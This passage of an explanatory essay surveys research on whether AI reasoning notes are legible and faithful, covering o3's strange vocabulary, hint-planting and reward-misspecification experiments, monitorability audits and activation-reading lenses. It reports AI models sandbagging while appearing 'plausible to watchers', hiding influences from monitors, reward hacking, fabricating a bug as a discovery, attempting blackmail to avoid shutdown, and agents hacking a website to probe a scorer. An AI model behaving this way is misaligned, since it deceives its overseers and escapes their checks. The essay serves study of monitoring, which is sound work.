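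The strange words could also be useful without meaning anything. 1a3orn suggests that a block of nonsense may help a stuck model by pushing its old line of reasoning further back in the text, which makes a fresh approach more likely. If so, the nonsense should come in large blocks and be rarer in models that can use tools, since calling a tool also interrupts a line of thought. Arun Jose, who studied illegible notes in several models, proposed a different mechanism in a comment on 1a3orn's post. A model passes through all its layers for every token it writes, so extra tokens may give it more opportunities to compute, whatever the words are. Jose expected that removing the extra tokens would reduce performance slightly.

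Finally, the words may be by-products of training with no function. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt, so if a model happens to repeat a word after a useful step and then gets the right answer, training makes both the step and the repetition more likely. 1a3orn calls such words "spandrels", a term from evolutionary biology for features that arise as side effects. A technical report from Meta on one of its coding models, which Schoen quoted in the comments, supports part of this account. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later when some attempts containing it succeeded.

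For o3, the by-products may have come from a different stage of training. Schoen reported in 2026 that the long repetitive runs were far rarer before the model's safety training and seemed to result from it. That training included example notes for the model to imitate. Schoen found the result surprising, and few transcripts from before the safety training are public. If Schoen is right, the repeated "disclaim" and the changing use of "scoreboard" have different origins, and evidence that the first is meaningless does not show that the second is too.

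1a3orn also considers two less likely causes. First, learned habits might conflict when a question combines unfamiliar topics. If so, strange language should be more common on unusual questions but should not increase much over training. Second, a model might deliberately hide its reasoning from people. It should then use strange words most where it expects someone to check its behaviour, but o3 used "marinade" slightly more on dull science questions than on alignment tests. This is fair evidence against concealment as the reason for "marinade", though it does not rule out concealment elsewhere in the notes.

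The table lists what the four main explanations predict. 1a3orn gives predictions about deletion for most of them, and the predictions about replacement follow from the explanations.

| Explanation | Delete the strange words | Replace them with unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Private meaning that aids reasoning | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Shorthand | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
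| Useful filler | Accuracy falls somewhat | Little change if the length stays the same |
| By-product of training | Little or no change | Little or no change |

Replacing the words with a proposed English translation would test the translation too. If "watchers" means "graders", the model should continue in much the same way after the swap. In all these tests, though, the edited notes are unlike anything the model normally writes, and that alone can make it perform worse. A small drop in accuracy could therefore come from the editing, even if the words had no function.

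### What happened when a researcher removed illegible text

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose tested open models including DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond set three times each, without the usual answer choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the notes for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. R1's notes averaged 4.30.

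Jose then cut the notes off where the illegibility score went above 6 and made the model answer at once, which lowered its accuracy. The original test divided the notes into chunks of 5,000 characters, so the cut might also have removed a lot of readable text, but chunks of 500 characters gave similar results. Jose concluded that the models were making some use of the illegible text.

Cutting the notes removes everything after the cut, including ordinary reasoning, so the fall in accuracy does not show that the strange words meant anything. Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and 5 of the pens are broken. A model counting the working pens writes: "12 times 8 is 96. Overshadow vantage 96 minus 5 disclaim 91 marinade." If someone cuts the notes before "overshadow", the model may answer 96 instead of 91 because it has lost the subtraction, even if the odd words contributed nothing. Forum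 readers raised this objection to Jose's test. The cut also leaves the model with fewer tokens in which to compute, so accuracy would fall even if the strange words were meaningless but useful as filler.

A more careful test would delete only the words that seemed senseless, then train the model on the cleaned notes so that they were no longer unfamiliar. One critic predicted that accuracy would fall by no more than 3% in any of the models Jose had studied. Jose expected a larger fall where notes were as illegible as o3's, but had not run the experiment. Someone would also have to decide which words were senseless. In one case where the right answer was three, the gibberish included the words "leading possibly to three product calculation". When Jose asked a Claude model to explain the passage, it replied only that it was confused.

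A more basic problem with the R1 results is that they changed when the model ran on a different host. Jose had run R1 through an outside hosting company rather than DeepSeek's own service. nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with the same code and a different host. The average illegibility score fell from about 4.3 to about 2.3, and no set of notes scored above 5. The share of correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%.

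The improvement was largest on the questions where R1 had been hardest to read. On questions whose original notes averaged at least 7 for illegibility, the first host's R1 was wrong 78% of the time and the second host's 48%. nostalgebraist concludes that the first host had probably set the model up badly. Both hosts seem to have stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision does not explain the difference.

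Jose agreed that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results and left some of the paper's claims without good evidence. But Jose still argued that illegible reasoning might help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help it more. Jose had also drawn 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall relationship between legibility and accuracy, though the two were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions. The results for QwQ may depend less on the host, but Jose was not confident of that.

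As this case shows, strange text can also be meaningless because the software running the model is faulty. A software fault cannot explain the changes Schoen and Nitishinskaya found in o3, since OpenAI was studying its own model and the usage shifted gradually during training.

### Asking o3 about its own words

If o3's words had stable private meanings, o3 might be able to explain them. nostalgebraist gave the model a string of eight words it often uses and asked it to think until it had worked out what they meant. It counted letters, tried ciphers and listed synonyms, as a person might with a crossword clue. At one point it started repeating the words itself, writing the same 14-word phrase 14 times, but it never mentioned the resemblance.

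Another LessWrong user put some of the words into a request for a sudoku puzzle. o3 ignored them but commented on random words substituted for them, which suggested that the strange words might work as padding the model has learned to disregard. A second user tried the same request and found a much less clear difference, and neither user ran the test enough times to establish a pattern.

These tests are evidence against the idea that o3 has a vocabulary it could translate on request. They are weaker evidence on whether the words affect its reasoning, because a model may process a word differently when it reads it in a user's message than when it writes it in its own notes. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers also shows that a model can use a method it cannot describe.

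### One sentence read two ways

The word "watchers" in the sample can be read as a reference to human overseers or as meaningless. In the full passage, o3 writes about possibly sabotaging a task by giving poor or constant predictions, then says the aim is "to appear plausible to watchers—they might run tests".

If "watchers" means overseers, the model is planning to do bad work and hide this from whoever checks it. An operator who reads the word this way should hold back the predictions and test them.

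If "watchers" is noise, the operator can delete it. The remaining text still includes the plan to give poor predictions, and it still gives "they might run tests" as the model's reason for wanting to appear plausible. The operator should therefore test the predictions on this reading too.

The choice matters much more in another o3 sample, where the model wrote "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers" after several lines of similar text. This might be a plan to give overseers some kind of disclaimer if "watchers" refers to them, but there may be no plan if the word is noise. The text has no pronoun or verb that would show what "watchers" refers to.

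Other transcripts can show whether the model normally uses "watchers" to mean people or systems that check its work, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya's counts make that meaning more likely for o3. What the model does next is better evidence of what it means in this case. If it then adjusts its answer so that a test would not expose it, that supports reading "watchers" as overseers.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence still. OpenAI ran one of its sandbagging tests in two versions, one in which a score above a threshold would block the model's deployment and another in which a score below it would. Talk of being evaluated increased over training only in the first version, where a low score would allow deployment. A researcher could vary the chance of inspection in the same way and see whether "watchers" became more or less frequent. The researcher could also replace "watchers" with "graders"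 in some runs and "curtains" in others, then compare how the model continued.

Even the overseer interpretation can go beyond the evidence. 1a3orn takes the watchers in the longer passage to be people who might read the model's notes. But the watchers in the passage only run tests, which suggests someone checking the predictions, or an automated grader. An operator would want to know which of these the model means, because a model that believes someone is reading its notes has a reason to write them differently.

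### Differences between developers and generations

In October 2025, Jose commented on 1a3orn's post that DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 also produced strange notes, that QwQ did so to a lesser extent, and that only Anthropic's models seemed free of them. The evidence about R1 has since weakened. nostalgebraist, who has read notes from many developers' models, found none as strange as o3's. Schoen said the vocabulary did not appear in OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, either.

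In 2026 they disagreed about what this pattern shows. Schoen argued that outcome-based reinforcement learning shifts the meanings of words unless developers prevent it, so readable notes are a sign that a developer has trained them to be readable, directly or by accident. nostalgebraist objected that no evidence could count against this view, because strange notes would confirm it and readable notes could always be attributed to training that nobody outside the company had seen. nostalgebraist thought that readability depends on details of the training and on how the model wrote before reinforcement learning.

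The objection is strong against comparisons between commercial models, because developers rarely publish enough about how they trained the notes. It is weaker against OpenAI's study of successive versions of o3, where usage changed within a single training run. But o3 is only one model, and GPT-5 is not clearly a second case, because OpenAI may have trained it partly on o3's notes and it could have inherited the vocabulary from them.

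Later OpenAI models' notes are strange in a different way: they sometimes include foreign words in non-Latin scripts. Apollo Research found that these scripts made up 0.55% of the tokens in the notes of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, or about one in 180, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. OpenAI published the measurements in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card in February 2026. Apollo also found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops.

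A reader with a dictionary can understand a Chinese word that makes sense in an English sentence much more easily than "overshadow" used as a command. The measure also covers only the script in which words are written, so it misses odd uses of English words, such as GPT-5's "Now overshadow". GPT-5 scored close to zero.

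## Can readable reasoning be taken at its word?

A chain of thought in plain English can still misrepresent how a model reached its answer. When researchers plant a hint in a question, models often follow the hint without mentioning it in their chain of thought. The chain of thought is more reliable when the model has to write out steps to reach its answer, but how much it has to write varies from model to model.

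Suppose a company asks a model to choose between two suppliers, and the model also sees an email in which a manager says she likes one of them, Northgate. The model's written reasoning compares prices and delivery times, then recommends Northgate. If the email decided the matter, the reasoning omits the cause of the answer. If the model had settled on Northgate before it wrote anything, the comparison is a rationalisation. Or the comparison may have influenced the choice, along with a judgement about the suppliers' reputations that the model never wrote down. The company would read the same sensible paragraph in each case. To tell the cases apart, someone has to know what influenced the answer, so researchers introduce an influence themselves.

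### Planting a hint in the question

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) adapted it to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Young asked each model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted the hint as an influence and checked whether the model's notes acknowledged it. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose notes acknowledged the hint.

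Both studies used six kinds of hint. One cited an expert's opinion, another claimed that the model had given the hinted answer before, and a third placed the hinted option first in the list. The other three put the answer in the question's metadata, described what an automated grader expected, or offered an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access.

Young reports that Chen and colleagues found Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Notes that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it, so length was not a sign of candour. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

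Young's models disclosed the hint more often than those in the earlier study, in 69.7% of 10,276 switched answers. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more generous, and the hosted model may have changed between the studies. A disclosure rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and an operator cannot assume the same rate in another setting.

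The result also depends on what counts as disclosure. Young scored the same notes in two ways. The first method counted notes as disclosure if they contained a telltale phrase, such as a mention of the professor, and had three language models vote on the rest. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the notes relied on the hint to reach the answer.

| Hint | Disclosed, phrase search and vote | Disclosed, Claude Sonnet 4 |
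|---|---|---|
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer in metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader's expected answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The largest disagreement concerns the hint that gives a professor's opinion. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude Sonnet 4 did not find that the reasoning relied on the opinion. A mention might alert an operator to the hint, but it would not show that the hint had changed the answer.

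Some of the apparent concealment may be due to chance. Young compared each hinted answer with a single answer given without the hint, and a model that was already unsure might have switched to the hinted option anyway. The hint would then not have influenced the answer, so leaving it out of the notes would not be concealment.

### Hints that take some working out

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that models can hide simple influences more easily than complicated ones. A model can follow the hint "the answer is C" without writing anything down, but it may have to write out steps if the hint gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4. If A counts as 0, X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for C. A model that has to write out these steps cannot follow the hint without leaving evidence in its reasoning.

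Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they chose 60 difficult science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, so that it was less likely to take the hint because it didn't know the answer. They then measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave that answer with no hint.

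With simple hints, every model showed some excess of silent following, from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The highest was 17 points, for Qwen3.5-122B, but the researchers tested that model with a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always showed its working.

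This is good evidence that current models leave traces when misbehaviour requires written calculation, but weaker evidence about why they do. Dhoot and colleagues cannot tell whether a model ignored a complex hint because it could not decode it or because it was less willing to follow a hint it had to reason about openly.

Models also differ in how hard a task must be before they need to write out their reasoning. On multi-digit multiplication, writing notes raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12, because Opus could do most of the work without notes. So even if one model has to write out its steps on a task, another may be able to leave them out.

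Models also wrote out their reasoning when they did not need to. They silently followed complex hints at most 30% of the time, for every model and type of complex hint, even where the model could have decoded the hint without writing out the steps. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made models write out their reasoning by habit. Further training could break that habit, especially if it rewarded a model for evading a monitor.

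They also followed one model, OLMo-3, through its stages of training, using saved versions its developers had published. After supervised fine-tuning, the model tended to admit the conflict between its own result and the planted one, as in "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it towards responses that raters preferred, it took the hint less often, in 15% of cases, down from 19%. But when it did take the hint, it was more likely to find an argument that made the planted answer look like its own discovery. In one case it reinterpreted the question and then wrote "This resolves the confusion" in its notes. A developer who tracked only how often the model took the hint would have seen an improvement, even though the share of hint-following answers whose notes didn't credit the hint rose from 43% to 57%.

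### Influences that arrive through tools

In most of these experiments, the hint is in the question itself, but an AI agent is more likely to come across the manager's email while searching an inbox. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the hint's location affects disclosure in 15 open-weight models.

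The researchers gave each model material that revealed someone's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, and a task that the preference could influence. One task concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same text appeared either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Some versions summarised the preference, and others left the model to infer it from raw emails, notes or browsing history. The researchers counted a disclosure only if the model's own notes recorded a decision to tailor the answer, because a model can mention a preference and then endorse it throughout without stating the connection.

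All 15 models disclosed less often when the text came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

Gema and colleagues did not test whether the notes caused the answers. Each preference had two sides, so an answer could match a note by coincidence, which may explain some of the cases where the reasoning didn't mention the note. Coincidence is a less convincing explanation for the difference between tool results and user messages, because the text was identical in both.

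### Rewards that contradict the instructions

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) examines influences that, unlike a planted hint, come from training and appear nowhere in the prompt. Developers often reward something slightly different from what they ask for, because they cannot check every aspect of a complicated task. Yan and Hewitt found that a model's output changes to suit the reward while its written reasoning remains about the request.

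Yan and Hewitt used three tasks. In the first, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. In the second, the model divided preference points between two responses that people had rated as equal, and the reward favoured the response from a Gemini model over the one from Claude. In the third, the model was asked to write working code, but the reward favoured programs that passed some tests and failed others. For each task, they trained one copy of each of three open models on the flawed reward and another on the intended one, with identical prompts.

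Copies trained on the flawed reward exploited it in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the control copies. A separate model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read the task and the notes, but not the final output, and judged whether the writer was pursuing the stated goal. It flagged only 18% of the exploiting responses. On the first task, models wrote notes that were mainly about staying within the length limit, then wrote up to three times the permitted length. In some coding runs the notes shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

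Yan and Hewitt also scored the monitor by multiplying the share of flawed-reward responses it flagged by the share of control responses it did not flag. Flagging half of all responses at random would score 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17, mainly because it missed so many flawed-reward responses. It did no better overall when they removed the word limit from the prompt, so the monitor can fail even when the instruction does not openly contradict the reward.

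These results concern only what the notes reveal, since a monitor that also saw the outputs could have counted the words. They are also compatible with the findings on complex hints, because a model can write too much or favour one style of response out of habit, without working anything out in its notes.

Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy called reward description training for developers who do not know how their reward is flawed. The developer first trains a model as usual and saves its responses and their rewards. A second model compares high-scoring and low-scoring responses and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward favours. The developer keeps the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when added to its prompt. The developer then restarts training with that description in half of the prompts, but removes it from those prompts when computing each update, so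 the model learns to write the description in its notes without being given it.

After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the responses that exploited the reward, up from 18%, and the combined score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. A stricter score, which also penalises flags on harmless responses from the badly trained copies, rose from 0.13 to 0.37. One model's notes on the coding task now included "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still exploited the reward 79% of the time, and the monitor raised more false alarms about correctly trained copies, especially on the preference task.

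The remedy makes notes more useful to a monitor but does not guarantee that they are faithful, because a second model guessed the description from the rewards and training taught the first model to repeat it. On the word-limit task, Yan and Hewitt gave both kinds of notes to an untrained model, and they led to overlong responses about equally often. The ordinary notes already contained what was needed to exceed the limit, a list of many topics to cover, but a reader would not recognise that list as a violation.

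### Five conditions for relying on the notes

Davies and Bearman set out five conditions that must all hold before an operator can rely on a chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. For each condition, they propose something that developers should disclose. They compared these proposals with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, and gave all three companies the same marks.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should disclose | Audit result |
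|---|---|---|---|
| The notes exist and the model needs them for complex reasoning | The model reasons in vectors instead of text | Raw notes and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read the notes | Language drift | A legibility score for several kinds of task | Partial |
| The notes are faithful | Rationalisation, text that only supports hidden computation, or coded messages | Results from several faithfulness tests | Partial |
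| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or the notes persuade it | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses | Partial |
| Reading the notes adds something to watching actions | Actions alone reveal as much | Detection rates with actions only, notes only and both | Full |

The third condition needs several tests because hint experiments detect only some kinds of unfaithfulness. Researchers can alter a model's notes, or cut them as Jose did with DeepSeek-R1's, to find out whether the model depends on their content. They can also check for coded messages by paraphrasing the notes without changing the apparent meaning. If performance drops, the exact wording was carrying information that an ordinary reader would miss.

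Even faithful notes can mislead a monitor. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's assessment of its own security incidents, which describes a monitor that accepted a model's written argument that its actions were permissible. On the fifth condition, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors that could read the notes did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only actions. That advantage may not extend to every influence. Gema and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the notes along with the rest of the transcript, and detected a benefit only for preferences in the user's message, not for those that came through a tool.

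Davies and Bearman conclude that full disclosure is feasible because at least one developer has reported every indicator. By their own scoring, this is true only if partial reports count. A developer can receive a partial mark for testing only one domain, publishing the result in a research paper instead of a system card (the safety document released with a model), or offering summaries in place of raw notes. Developers also use different definitions and mostly private tests, so outsiders can rarely repeat a result or compare figures between developers.

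### Summaries of hidden reasoning

Some developers offer a summary instead of the raw notes, because competitors could train models on the notes and because the notes sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The summary adds another translation between the model and the reader. It may omit part of the notes, which may themselves omit what drove the answer.

OLMo-3 wrote that it would go with B without being sure why, and a summary could easily omit this. It might state only that the model compared its result with the information provided and selected B. This would be accurate, but a reader would no longer know that the model's own calculation had pointed to C.

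Young measured a related loss between notes and final answers. A search for phrases connected with the hints found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the notes and about 28.6% of the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but there is little reason to mention a professor's opinion when answering a science question. Summaries serve a different purpose from answers, so we can't use these figures to estimate how much summaries leave out. Measuring that would require scoring raw notes and their summaries for the same disclosures.

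Dhoot and colleagues do not say whether they read raw notes or summaries for the commercial models. If they read summaries, some of GPT-5.5's 38-point excess could have arisen because the summaries left out hints that the model's own notes mentioned.

Davies and Bearman recommend giving raw notes to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot assessment of risks from their internal models.

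### What developers reported about their 2026 models

In July 2025, about forty researchers from the main AI companies and several other organisations asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards. TNW (2026) cited the request after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning notes were substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models.

OpenAI meant by this that Astra's chain of thought contained less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior", according to the system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when the monitor had the full context. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that in one test, just telling Astra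 about a monitor could make it shorten its notes disproportionately.

Astra is also better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its notes, and OpenAI described the set of tasks it can complete without notes as "greatly expanded". This expansion weakens the protection that Dhoot and colleagues found, because fewer tasks now require the model to write out its steps. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra's architecture lets it reason more between written words, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

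In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though most of the evidence came from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. That caution matters here because people will also observe fewer failures in a model whose notes reveal less.

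According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. With the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's recent audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models.

Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", yet called its chain of thought "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Both statements can be true, because notes can be easy to read and still contain less of what a monitor needs, as the notes about word limits did. The company also found that Argon had no more control over its notes than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for their length, so greater control is an unlikely explanation for the difficulty. Google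 DeepMind does not systematically publish faithfulness tests in its safety reports, so outsiders have little basis for choosing between the other explanations.

### Inferring why agents acted

After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. In August 2026 it reported that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to understand how an evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR was right to say "seemed", because records can establish what the agents did, but their motive has to be inferred from their actions and what they wrote.

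The experiments suggest that some parts of the agents' notes are more trustworthy than others. An operation with many steps probably requires written planning, so the notes are likely to contain much of the plan. The reason for adopting the plan requires no calculation, so an agent could leave it out or supply a plausible one afterwards. Agents trained on a flawed reward might also have developed a habit of investigating scorers, and never explain that habit in their notes.

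Later actions would help separate the two motives. An agent trying to get the answers would probably copy and use them once it could reach them. An agent trying to understand the scorer would probably keep examining how it assigned marks, even with the answers available. OpenAI could also rerun the evaluation in a sealed copy, explain the scoring rules to some agents in advance, and see whether those agents examined the scorer less.

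## How do tools turn activations into words?

A model's activations may contain the reason for an action even when its notes leave that reason out. Researchers have several tools for putting activations into words, and the tools differ in how much they add. A simple one compares the activation with the model's vocabulary and lists the closest words. Others use a language model to write whole sentences, which are easier to read but can include things that were never in the activation.

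### The logit lens

A language model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. To choose the next token, it multiplies its final activation by each of these vectors, which gives every token a score called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to an activation from an earlier layer:

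lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it as the model does before producing output, and W is the table of token vectors. Fang and Marks used this method to find English words in their cipher model's activations.

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers and its vocabulary has three words, with the vectors (1, 0) for "Russian", (0, 1) for "vodka" and (−1, 0) for "tea". At some layer the activation is (2, 1). Leaving out the rescaling, we score each word by multiplying the activation's numbers by the matching numbers in the word's vector and adding the results. "Russian" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, "vodka" scores 1 and "tea" scores −2. Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 0.14. It then divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of about 0.72 for "Russian", 0.27 for "vodka" and 0.01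 for "tea".

Suppose that this layer stores its two numbers in the opposite order from the final layer. The same state then appears as (1, 2), and the logit lens gives "vodka" a probability of 0.71 and "Russian" 0.26. The reading looks as confident as before, but it is wrong because the lens decodes every layer's numbers as if they were in the final layer's order.

According to *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for a later tool, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the language models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It still produced words, because softmax always divides all the probability among the tokens in the vocabulary. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the lens works at that layer.

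Researchers still use the logit lens for a quick first look and as a baseline for newer tools. It is most reliable in a model's later layers, where the activations are already structured much like those in the final layer.

### Correcting for differences between layers

In the example, putting the two numbers back in order before applying the lens would restore the right reading. The tuned lens learns a correction of this kind for each layer. It multiplies the activation by a matrix A, adds a vector b, and then applies the logit lens. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final output.

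That training target introduces a different error. Suppose that whenever the small model represents "Russian" at this layer, it later writes "vodka". Training then favours a correction that turns "Russian" into "vodka", because this matches the output better. A reader would learn what the model is about to write but not the step that led to it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this error in practice. To answer one of their prompts with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from a little over a third of the way through the layers, which displaced "Mars". In the earliest layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of b, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens is still the best of these tools for predicting a model's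 output early, but the researchers found it less useful than the logit lens for finding intermediate steps.

Their own tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the layer by measuring causes instead of learning to predict the output. If we change one number in an activation slightly, the numbers in the model's final activations change too. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The researchers average it over 1,000 passages of text, and over every position t in a passage and every position t′ from t onwards:

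J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(this layer, t)

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

In the small model, changing either stored number affects the final number in the other position. The Jacobian is therefore a matrix that swaps the two numbers, and multiplying (1, 2) by it gives (2, 1), which again translates to "Russian".

The averaging picks out the words that an activation tends to make the model write across many contexts. Because the average includes later positions, these may be words the model would write only if the subject came up. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model had to compute. The J-lens found that word more reliably than the logit lens and the tuned lens on all six sets. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

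The J-lens gives a ranked list of single tokens, and a reader has to guess how they fit together. For example, when someone gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, "fake" and "fraud" were among the top words while the model read them. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to insert one itself and present it as a discovery, "fake" was again among the top words. An operator who saw only the list could not tell whether the model had noticed a deception or was planning one.

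In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the readings, which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for those words and about two dozen related ones from the activations. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before the removal. Here, the results support reading "fake" as a judgement about the scenario.

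### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

A sparse autoencoder does not start from the vocabulary. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction and each f is its strength, which is zero for most features at any one time. Training penalises poor reconstruction and the use of too many features.

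The features come without names. To label one, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. They can also apply the logit lens to the feature's direction and use the words it promotes as the label. The label is a second translation, and it can be wrong even when the feature is a real and useful part of the activation.

Suppose a feature is most active on passages about Moscow and St Petersburg, and a person or language model labels it "Russia" without seeing the passages where it is weakly active. If those include passages about Oslo and Winnipeg, the feature may be closer to "cold cities". An operator who sees the "Russia" label on a document about Norway would wonder why it was there.

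The description of an activation also depends on which features the autoencoder has learned. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild the activation (2, 1) from two features, perhaps labeled "Russian" and "vodka". One that had learned the direction (2, 1) could rebuild it from a single feature, which someone might label "Russian drinks". Both reconstructions are perfect, so reconstruction quality cannot show which description is closer to what the model uses.

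Researchers began using sparse autoencoders to interpret language models in 2023, and now often combine them with other tools. Lindsey and colleagues used features similar to those from sparse autoencoders to trace the Texas step in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to check how much of an activation the J-lens misses. They found that few of the features lie close to the J-lens's directions and that the rest mainly concern syntax and low-level bookkeeping.

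### Patching an activation into a prompt

A language model can also describe an activation in its own words. Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, copy an activation from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on a text and saves an activation. She then writes a second prompt with a placeholder, such as the X in "Explain what X means", and replaces the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The model continues the second prompt as if the saved activation had come from a word in that position.

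This requires no training, and the result can be a sentence instead of a list. But the answer also depends on the second prompt and on all the knowledge stored in the model. Suppose the activation represents vodka and the second prompt is a question about which country X comes from. The model may well output "Russia", even if nothing about Russia played a part in the first run. In that case, the answer would be correct about vodka but wrong as a description of the original computation.

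Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used Patchscopes as a baseline in *Activation Oracles*. The models, which had not been trained to read activations, did little better than chance when asked to use them to classify texts. The researchers think this is probably more because the models are sensitive to the wording of the prompt than because they lack the basic ability.

Some newer tools also use Patchscopes. The Activation Difference Lens, for example, subtracts a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterwards, then uses Patchscopes and steering to interpret the difference. It needs roughly 100 tuning runs for each task, and the steering works best when it is strong enough to make the model's output almost incoherent.

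### Training a model to answer questions about activations

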